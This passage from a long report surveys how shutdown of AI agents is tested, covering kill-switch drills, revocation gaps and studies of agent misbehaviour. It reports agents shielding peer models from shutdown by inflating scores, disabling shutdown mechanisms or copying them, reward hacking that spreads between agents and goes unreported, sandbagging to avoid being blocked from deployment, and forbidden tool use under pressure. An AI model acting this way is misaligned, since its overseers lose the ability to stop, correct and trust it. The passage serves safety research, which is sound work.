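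The final SWE-chat score is still close to 0.807, the judges' average score for a separate set of transcripts from real use. So the judges tended to suspect a test even when there was none, and they found the SWE-chat trials no more suspicious than real work. However, the judges were not the agents being tested, so their scores do not show what those agents recognised or whether it changed their replies.

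### Stops that nobody requests

ShutdownMod counts a reply alone as a stop. It also begins only when the request arrives, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never sending one would look fully compliant. Palisade's design can detect some interference of this kind because the agent can reach the shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. They also note that they tested only goals given in the prompt. An agent that had acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more strongly, and it might also hide that goal by complying with every request in a test.

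One experiment tested whether agents would prevent the shutdown of other agents. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses gave seven models jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another AI model's work or managing its files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that all seven sometimes protected the other model without being asked. Some inflated its scores, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied it to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the other model had been a good collaborator. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

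Song told Kahn that her team doesn't know why the models behave this way. The paper's possible explanations include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training. Google DeepMind researchers had reported in March 2026 that models' efforts to save themselves almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Song says her team's prompts contained no such language, so such prompting may not explain her team's results. The scenarios were artificial, although Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied the other model in harnesses that companies use.

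The inflated scores may be the most troublesome result for a company that uses one agent to supervise another. The supervised agent could keep running even if it would obey any stop request, because nobody reading the supervisor's reports would see a reason to send one.

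## Drills of stops enforced from outside the agent

An enforced stop depends on software, outside services and staff all working at short notice, and a drill checks whether they do. An alarm usually prompts the order to stop, so organisations also need to test how often their monitors miss real trouble or raise false alarms.

Much of a drill can run without a language model. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls of six agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) with short programs that called no model, so the results did not depend on a model's output. Drills with real agents are still worthwhile. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, found six defects when real agents ran on a system that had already handled scripted jobs. In one, the stop signal reached each agent but not the simulation the agent had started.

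### Running a drill

The tester starts by listing every running instance, including sub-agents, background sessions and scheduled jobs, along with the credentials each one holds. It helps to use two independent records, such as the harness's log and the model provider's bill, because nobody will notice that the stop missed an agent if the only list omits it.

The tester then decides what evidence will count as a stop. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the usual signs establish little. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that a service accepted or attempted the request, and the exit of a process shows only that this process has ended. After a token is revoked, credentials derived from it may still work. In their example, a message already waiting in a queue can still cause an action even though all three checks succeed. Zhu and Wang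 therefore allow a verdict of "indeterminate" when the evidence is incomplete, so that a timeout or a silent service doesn't count as success.

Drills should issue the stop order at different points in a task. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes interrupting a harness in the middle of a model's reply, killing it after two of three tool results have arrived, and cutting the connection while a tool is still running. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, passed a scripted test of the central rule that no new tool call or model request may start after a stop. It still failed the wider checklist item on stopping, which fails if any tested part fails, so a drill that checked only the central rule would have missed the problem.

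Next, the tester repeats the stop with something broken:

- **Lost network.** The tester cuts the path that carries the order to some of the agents but leaves their tools reachable. Cutting everything would halt the agents' work anyway and hide the fault.
- **Unavailable controller.** The tester shuts down the service that issues stop orders and checks whether the agents halt, continue or continue for a limited time.
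- **Dead coordinator.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a coordinating agent pass a shutdown on to its sub-agents, and that orphaned agents shut down after a time limit. Ending the coordinator abruptly, before it can pass anything on, tests the time limit.
- **Absent responder.** The first person on call doesn't answer, and the tester times how long the alert takes to reach someone else with authority to stop the agent.

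Drills can expose basic mistakes in a kill switch. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, gives sample code for an agent that checks an outside flag before every action. The flag is an environment variable, a setting that a program copies when it starts, so changing it from another window does not affect an agent that is already running. The agent also continues if the flag is missing, although the post recommends switches that fail safe. Hemingway offers the code only as an example and suggests a shared database for real use, but a single drill on a running agent would have revealed that changing the flag does not stop it.

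After the halt, the tester watches for leftover activity at least until the slowest scheduled job or retry could have finished. In the coding example from the first section, a five-minute watch would miss a release due in twenty minutes. The tester also tries each old credential directly against the service that should refuse it, and checks whether a harmless job planted in the queue before the stop still runs.

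Restoring an agent to service also needs testing, because the cause of the problem may remain in its memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes agents whose stored notes included revoked policies. On the two vulnerable memory systems, agents took unsafe actions based on these policies in 468 of 540 trials when their prompt had no rule against it. With such a rule, they did so in 116 of 900 trials, 83 of which came from one scenario about deleting backups. A filter that removed revoked entries before the agent could read them reduced both figures to zero. An operator who restores an agent with its old memory may therefore have to stop it again.

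### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time from the order to the last action by any instance | An average hides the slowest instance |
| Actions completed after the order | Count changes in the databases, mail servers and other systems the agents use | The harness's own log may leave out actions that finish elsewhere |
| Instances missed | Compare what is still running with the independent list | An incomplete list hides the instances most likely to escape |
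| Restarts | Count instances that resume without an authorised decision | A short watch misses slow retries |
| False stops | Count halts that nobody with authority ordered, and healthy agents that a genuine order halted by mistake | A quiet test system may produce few of them |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording the withdrawal of an agent's authority and the end of its activity as two timestamped events, and measuring the time to halt as the interval between them. The two records often come from different machines, so their clocks have to agree. Checks for whether the agent has stopped also have to be frequent enough to time the halt accurately. Metere reports that one agent's simulation was gone 58 milliseconds after the event that triggered its shutdown, but the figure is approximate because the test software checked only every 100 milliseconds.

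A fast agent can do a lot in a short time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives a simple bound for credentials that expire after a fixed time. If an agent performs v actions per second and its credential lasts Δt seconds, it can perform at most

v × Δt

actions after its authority ends. At five actions per second and a 60-second credential, that is 300. A credential that is good for a fixed number of actions gives a bound that doesn't depend on speed. If the agent has to renew it after every 20 actions, it can perform at most 20 more. Each credential has its own allowance, so a thousand agents could still perform 20,000 actions between them.

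Testers check for false stops by sending stop orders from people and agents that should not have the authority to give them. *When Child Inherits* (2026) describes a rule that only an agent's parent or the main agent may terminate it, and a practical system in which a sub-agent could terminate a sibling. A false stop can also happen without an order. When Metere started 16 agents at once, they collided while using the security device that verified them, and all 16 halted although the device was working properly.

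### Actions that arrive after a stop

Khan's tests are the broadest evidence on stops inside the harness. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the framework had reported to the caller that the run was cancelled. Usually the tool was running on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not interrupt. Timeouts varied more. Three frameworks let an action finish after the caller had received a timeout. A fourth, CrewAI, reported the timeout only once the action was complete. The OpenAI Agents SDK did not allow its built-in timeout to be attached to a tool that it couldn't interrupt, so the developer at least knows that the tool lacks this protection.

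Pauses for human approval had a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, and in all five, another action scheduled alongside it could run during the pause. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows on one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran before anyone answered it, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did. The gap is therefore predictable, and the operator can't close it by answering faster.

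These tests show what the frameworks allow, and they used the smallest programs that would reveal each fault. With real models, actions ran during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, on tasks that Khan had written to make this possible. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so this fault rarely mattered. Khan also built a gate outside the frameworks, which blocked all the failures but works only if every action has to pass through it.

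*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides revocation into six stages. The issuer records the revocation, queues a notice and receives an acknowledgement. A receiver then stores the notice, the gateways that check each tool call start refusing calls, and no further action takes effect. An operator's screen might show success at any of the first four stages, before any gateway has started refusing calls.

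The researchers connected eight gateways to two receivers and blocked the link between one receiver and its four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the gateways behind the blocked link still allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and all 112 took effect. The result was identical in 30 repetitions on each of two separately built systems. About half the calls got through because the researchers had assigned about half to those gateways, so the share does not estimate how often revocations fail. After the researchers restored the link, no more calls got through.

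Liu and colleagues also ran a live agent on ten tasks, twice under each condition, and revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the links to the gateways were working, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. When some gateways were cut off from the revocation notice, the agent made 344 more calls and caused 145 changes to files or databases. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and fairly weak model, but the fault lay in the gateways, so a newer model would have had the same opportunity to keep acting.

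Zhu and Wang reached a compatible result in a small simulation. Cancelling a task did not prevent an action that it had already scheduled, and neither did withdrawing its authority at the source. The action failed only when the system due to carry it out also had an order to refuse it. Zhu and Wang also warn that completely shutting down a worker shared by two departments can be a false stop, because the worker may still have valid work from one department after the other loses its authority.

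### Delays and group stops

Where gateways poll for revocations, the polling interval largely sets the delay. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports a test in which the software that approves actions checked for revocations every five seconds. It took 2.6 seconds on average to start refusing requests and 5.2 seconds at most, about what one would expect if revocations arrived at random between checks. In 1,000 simulated cases, the software lost contact with the revocation service and refused all requests once its stored information expired. It could still have approved actions for up to five seconds between losing contact and that expiry.

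Metere measured how quickly a whole group of agents could be stopped. Each of 16 agents held a ten-second permission that four coordinating programs kept renewing, much like the expiring authorisation that Nitzberg suggested for chips. When Metere killed two of the coordinators, the other two could not renew the permissions, and all 16 agents and their running simulations paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later. They resumed about two seconds after the coordinators came back. In a similar test, ordinary simulation jobs with six-second permissions paused after 3.2 seconds. An operator can therefore stop agents faster by shortening the permissions, but brief network faults will then cause more false stops.

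In another test, Metere simulated tampering with one agent's security device. The system killed that agent and its simulation and left the other 15 running. Removing a real device that supported all 16 processes of a job led to the first kill after 293 milliseconds. Two earlier runs had taken 285 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds. Three results, one of them about four times as long as the others, are too few to give a good estimate of the slowest stop to expect.

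Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system, and reports that every test passed after the company fixed the faults it found during testing. The tests ran on a single machine, where messages between coordinators are fast and reliable. The list of faults may be more useful to other operators than the pass rate. For instance, a removed device could not sign the message reporting its own removal, so the system at first kept its agent on the list of members. Liu and colleagues, Khan, and Zhu and Wang also tested their own designs. Their experiments show that these failures can happen and that certain designs prevent them, but none estimates how often a company's emergency stop would fail.

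### Commercial kill switches

Salesforce's MuleSoft and the security company CrowdStrike both sell kill switches for agents. The only public evidence for either product is the vendor's own claims.

MuleSoft advertises a kill switch that stops an AI agent "in seconds". In its launch announcement, the company says that the switch blocks the agent at every model proxy (a relay that passes requests from agents to a model) at once, and that one command later restores the agent to its exact earlier state. But according to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, administrators have to add the switch to each proxy they want to protect, and it works only on gateways the customer manages. An agent that could reach a model through an unprotected proxy might therefore keep running, and so might a program the agent had already started.

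The switch also depends on a person, who has to review the monitoring software's alert before quarantining the agent. By default, the software doesn't repeat the same kind of alert about the same agent for an hour, so a drill should test what happens when nobody reads the first alert. MuleSoft advises customers to try stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in live use, which would show whether the switch is connected properly. To test the larger claims, a customer would have to count requests at every proxy and at the model provider, and check what the agent's tools did in the meantime.

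CrowdStrike (2026) claims that its switch terminates malicious agents "in real time" and prevents them from running again anywhere in an organisation, but it gives no figure for "real time". The switch is very new. On September 3, SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike's product chief, AJ Shipley, had said the company did not yet have a kill switch, at least in the form customers might expect. To test whether the switch prevents an agent from running again, a customer could try to start the terminated agent on another machine, try to start a slightly altered copy, and check that similar but legitimate agents still work.

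### OpenAI's stop procedures

OpenAI announced new stop procedures in August 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July. The company now uses AI monitors that read its agents' reasoning and actions, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Other parts of the procedures are still in development.

| Procedure | What a drill would need to show |
|---|---|
| Staff receive a page for the most severe alerts, day or night, and can end the experiment | A planted alert reaches someone who can and will end it, including at night and on holidays |
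| Staff receive a notification within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing (a goal) | The slowest notifications arrive in time, even when many alerts arrive together |
| Teams pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Teams pause when the evidence is ambiguous and the experiment is expensive |
| A tool halts evaluations by workload, agent or task type (in development) | It finds every matching run, including mislabelled ones, and leaves the others alone |
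| The system ends an evaluation if paged staff don't respond within a short time (planned) | The evaluation ends when nobody answers, and also when the paging system is down |

The two 30-minute limits cover different steps, so an hour could pass between the monitor flagging something and the team pausing the agent without either limit being broken. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that hour. OpenAI could reduce the number by pausing first and investigating afterwards, though it would then interrupt more harmless work. Either way, the rule requires the team to justify letting the agent continue, which is a sensible default for a test environment.

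OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into another company's systems. Even if this is right, it covers only detecting the problem and delivering the alert. Replaying old records can't show how quickly a tired employee would have understood the alert or whether that person would have stopped a valuable experiment. A drill can test both, as long as the people on call don't know it is a drill.

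Automatic termination would not depend on someone being awake. But if acknowledging a page cancels the timer, an employee who acknowledges it and then does nothing will leave the agent running. A drill should therefore test this case. It should also count how many healthy evaluations the system ends, because staff who lose work to false stops may push for longer timers.

OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. The halting tool's categories will need similar care, because a command to halt all evaluations of one type would miss any that were misfiled. Testers should therefore plant a few misfiled evaluations.

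### Shutdown valves and trading systems

In a full proof test of a process plant's shutdown equipment, engineers simulate a dangerous reading at the sensor, check that the controller orders a shutdown, time the valve as it closes and return the equipment to service. Testing the valve alone would miss a broken connection between the sensor and the controller. A full test of an agent's shutdown begins with a planted alert and ends with a check of outside systems. Typing the command that ends a process tests only the last part of that chain. As the failure-on-demand formula showed, partial tests cannot make up for a lack of regular full tests, even if they are run often.

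Electronic trading is a closer parallel to AI agents, because software acts faster than people can review its actions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. It also requires stress tests as part of an annual self-assessment, including one that runs the system at twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A firm would learn most by cancelling its orders during that test, since an emergency is likely to involve unusual volume. Few organisations that run agents could say what their peak load is, but they could measure it.

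The rule covers only unexecuted orders, because a firm can't cancel a completed trade. Completed trades can be expensive, as Knight Capital, an American trading firm, found on the morning of August 1, 2012. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the SEC, the US securities regulator, reports that Knight's routing system sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, and made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time the firm stopped it, according to the order, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion more. Knight lost over $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

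Knight's risk-monitoring software was not linked to order entry, so exceeding the firm's financial limits did not stop the orders. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* adds that orders continued to go out while technicians looked for the cause. The SEC (2013) also found that Knight had not adequately reviewed whether its controls worked. A drill that pushed a test account past its limit could have revealed the missing link. The law firm WilmerHale concludes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that firms need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. OpenAI's planned automatic termination follows the same principle.

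The comparison with both fields is imperfect in several ways, most importantly because an agent may try to work around a stop. A closed valve stays closed unless something physical fails, and its next closure will be much like the last. Knight's router was faulty, but it wasn't trying to reach a goal. An agent that finds one tool blocked may try another, ask a different agent or write its own program. A drill with a cooperative agent can't show whether those workarounds would succeed.

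Liu and colleagues' live agent could retry, change tools or give up when a gateway refused it, and it gave up quickly, making only 31 further calls across 20 runs. But a stronger model might persist, and these gateways controlled the tools the agent had been given. A better drill would replace the agent with a program that tries every action the agent's permissions allow, which is in effect a penetration test of the stop. If that program can't get past the stop, the result depends much less on which model the organisation uses next.

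Plants and trading firms also usually know which state is safe. Many valves are safe when closed, and a trading firm's safe state is to have no open orders. An agent halted halfway through moving a customer database may leave two incomplete copies, so letting it finish one more step may be safest. Operators have to decide what the safe state is for each task before the drill.

The equipment in a plant changes rarely, and EU rules require trading firms to review any material change before it goes live. But an agent can change its own set-up during a job by installing a tool or starting a sub-agent. The list of running instances can therefore be out of date before the drill ends, so the tester needs to make a new one after the halt.

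## Experiments on pressure and on agents that recognise a test

An agent that passes its tests may still fail in real use, for three reasons. The tester may never have tried the conditions that cause failure, such as a tight deadline or a teammate who cheats. The tested system may have had different tools or filters from the one people use. Or the agent may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

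### Pressure that builds during a task

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what 12 models do when the permitted way of finishing a job keeps failing. Each agent had a role in a simulated workplace and two tools that could complete its task, one safe and one harmful. Its instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The researchers made the safe tool return an error every time and told the agent that its use of the tool was not the cause. The agent could keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

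The first message contained only the task. Up to 12 more followed, each more urgent than the last, from senders who ranged from an automated system to a board member. A run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or had worked through all the messages. The 979 scenarios covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and "self-proliferation", which includes copying itself and resisting interference. The researchers ran each scenario with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks:

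- **Time:** a deadline that moves from months away to less than an hour
- **Money:** losses that grow until the organisation is nearly bankrupt
- **Resources:** shrinking memory, computing power and supplies of reliable data
- **Self-preservation:** threats to restrict or replace the agent
- **Power:** offers of more authority and access
- **Weak oversight:** a falling chance that anyone will notice a violation

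Sehwag and colleagues call the last kind "evaluation awareness", but it concerns whether anyone is watching, not whether the agent thinks it is in a test.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool with no pressure | Used it by the end of the messages | Used it by the end when it had a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
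| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe without pressure, but by the end of the pressuring messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash had used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.

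Some of the increase may come from extra chances to misbehave, since the no-pressure figure covers one message and a full run has 13. If GPT-4o had an independent 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool after each message, it would do so in 46.5% of runs, almost exactly the measured rate. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half its measured rate, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain that result. A comparison group that received 12 neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition. The distinction matters less to an operator, since a long job also gives an agent many chances to misbehave.

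The tool's name also had a large effect. In one scenario, the researchers replaced a name that mentioned forcing "privilege escalation" with one about enabling direct access to logs, without changing what the tool did or the warnings. Across all scenarios, such renaming raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. Companies seldom give their own tools alarming names, so the last column may be closer to working conditions.

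When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models answered "no" in more than 99% of cases on average. Someone who tested only whether the agents knew the rules would therefore have expected almost no misuse.

The experiment is evidence that a test without pressure can miss a serious weakness. Its figures don't estimate how often agents misuse tools in ordinary use, where the safe method usually succeeds, and the models tested are more than a year old.

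*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used more varied situations, testing 24 models on 904 scenarios. In one, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism of a business plan. Some scenarios escalate only if the model begins to give way. An AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or higher counted as a pass. Pass rates ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

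Human raters gave the scenarios 4.1 out of 5 for realism. In a separate check of 50 conversations, the AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores, but the judge and the people agreed only 70% of the time on whether a conversation was a pass, a fail or borderline. Most of these conversations were borderline by design, so agreement is probably higher overall. Even so, a gap of one or two points between models means little.

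The two studies had different results on whether more capable models behave better. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between a model's overall behaviour and its general ability, while Sehwag and colleagues found almost none. The studies used different models, scenarios and measures of ability, so it is hard to say which finding would hold for a new model.

Petrova and Burden also found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on the others, except for self-preservation, which had almost no relationship to the rest. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will react to the threat of shutdown.

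Testers can add pressure without meaning to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), an AI auditor was told to get the tested model to secretly sabotage its task. The researchers also prepared a version of the instructions that omitted this goal and described the exercise as a benign evaluation. Comparing results from two such versions can show how much of the misbehaviour depends on the auditor looking for it.

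### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, although many agents now work in teams and read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied such teams in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Writing code to satisfy the faulty test was cheating, which every agent's instructions forbade.

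Agents running on the model GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In a team, each agent could open a file of its teammates' earlier code, labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and their teams had no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

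Cheats spread even when they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, because they copied the same cheat much more often with that label than without it. But agents can also learn from the code how to pass the test, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection.

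An operator who stops the first cheating agent would therefore need to remove its code from the shared file. Replacing the agents that saw the code may also help. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first file was empty. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

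Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating didn't always carry over.

A test of single agents would have measured only the 7%, however many trials it included. It would not have revealed the 94%, or that one agent's failure made the next more likely. Vaid recommends letting agents see the graded work of others during safety tests.

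The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so they don't show how often such an outbreak would begin at a company.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

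In such cases, it is harder to tell whether a bad example caused the cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that in another case, the agents that found a message board full of exploits were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments largely avoid this problem because the researcher chose what each agent saw.

### How current models compare

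In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

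GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The widest gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the order at the top is less certain. Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the work that agents do. Even a model that never cheated in them could cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios (the 95% upper bound). Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated in Vaid's experiments but did in Gray Swan's.

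Results also depend on the type of task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

An agent that hides its cheating can also make the measured rate too low. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into its tasks so that software, rather than people or AI judges, can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more dependable, at least for the planted loopholes.

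### Agents that recognise a test

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did this for o3 at different points in its training, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of responses with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant to improve the model's abilities. That stage included no alignment tests, though. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

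They also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. It was often hard to tell whether the model was treating the scenario as a test or as training, because its reasoning used the two ideas almost interchangeably. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was grading it, so a search for words like "test" would miss some of this reasoning.

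Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

A model that writes "this is a test" may still behave as it would have otherwise, and another model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about being tested, keep the task the same and compare the results.

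Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that earlier experiments on o3 found that recognising a test had a causal effect on how often it misbehaved. Their own results show that this recognition does not always make a model behave better. In one test, the model answers a private survey and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if its answers are too power-seeking. As training went on, the model reasoned more about oversight, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

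Two other tests gave opposite results when the researchers compared o3 after that stage of training with the version OpenAI released. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model became more honest or learned not to write such thoughts down.

In the other test, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that a high score will prevent its deployment. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour, here meaning deliberately doing badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model that reasons about a test can therefore look worse, as well as better, than it would in ordinary work.

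The weak-oversight messages in PropensityBench come closer to a direct experiment, because they changed what agents read about their chance of getting caught. The messages increased misuse, but the other five kinds of pressure did too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of being watched.

Testers can't fix the problem by discarding every run in which the agent mentions a test. Those runs may come mostly from the least realistic scenarios, and the remaining runs may include agents that recognised the test without saying so.

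### Replaying real use

Another approach is to build tests from real work, so that an agent has fewer signs of a test to recognise. Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into developers' recorded sessions, and their judges found the resulting sessions less test-like than benchmark runs. OpenAI uses a similar method on a much larger scale to predict how a new model will behave after release.

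In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with real ChatGPT conversations, using software to remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of replies showing each kind to forecast its rate after release, then compare the forecast with the actual rate. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

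The replayed conversations looked much more like ordinary use to GPT-5.2 than traditional tests did. The model labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as a test, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-bench, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog post about the research.

The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

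Replay also can't rule out very rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of replies. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure at that rate takes about 100,000 clean replies. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks, because testers can create the dangerous situation on purpose. Orders to stop are probably rare in ordinary conversations too, so a tester would have to add them, which may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

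Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Williams and colleagues found these forecasts weaker but still informative. People who agree to share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and AI use has changed since many of the chats took place.

### When the tested system differs from the real one

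Even with realistic conversations, a test can give the wrong rate of misbehaviour if the system around the model differs from the real one. To measure this error, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's release with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations were the same, so any large difference from the real rate had to come from the replay system.

Such differences caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

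Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had some success simulating these tools, but their main forecasts exclude traffic from OpenAI's coding agent. Their method also replays only one reply at a time, so it could miss a failure that develops over many steps.

Testers sometimes turn off a system's safeguards on purpose. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI wanted to see what the model would attempt without the filters meant to block cyberattacks, so it turned them off. In simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also describes tests with safeguards off, and cautions that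 the results do not reflect public use.

To estimate reliably how many attacks would get through in public use, a tester would need to run the same scenarios again with the filters on. Multiplying the attempt rate by the share of attacks that the filters usually miss is unreliable, because the filters may miss a larger share of this model's attacks.

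## Incidents in which real agents had to be stopped

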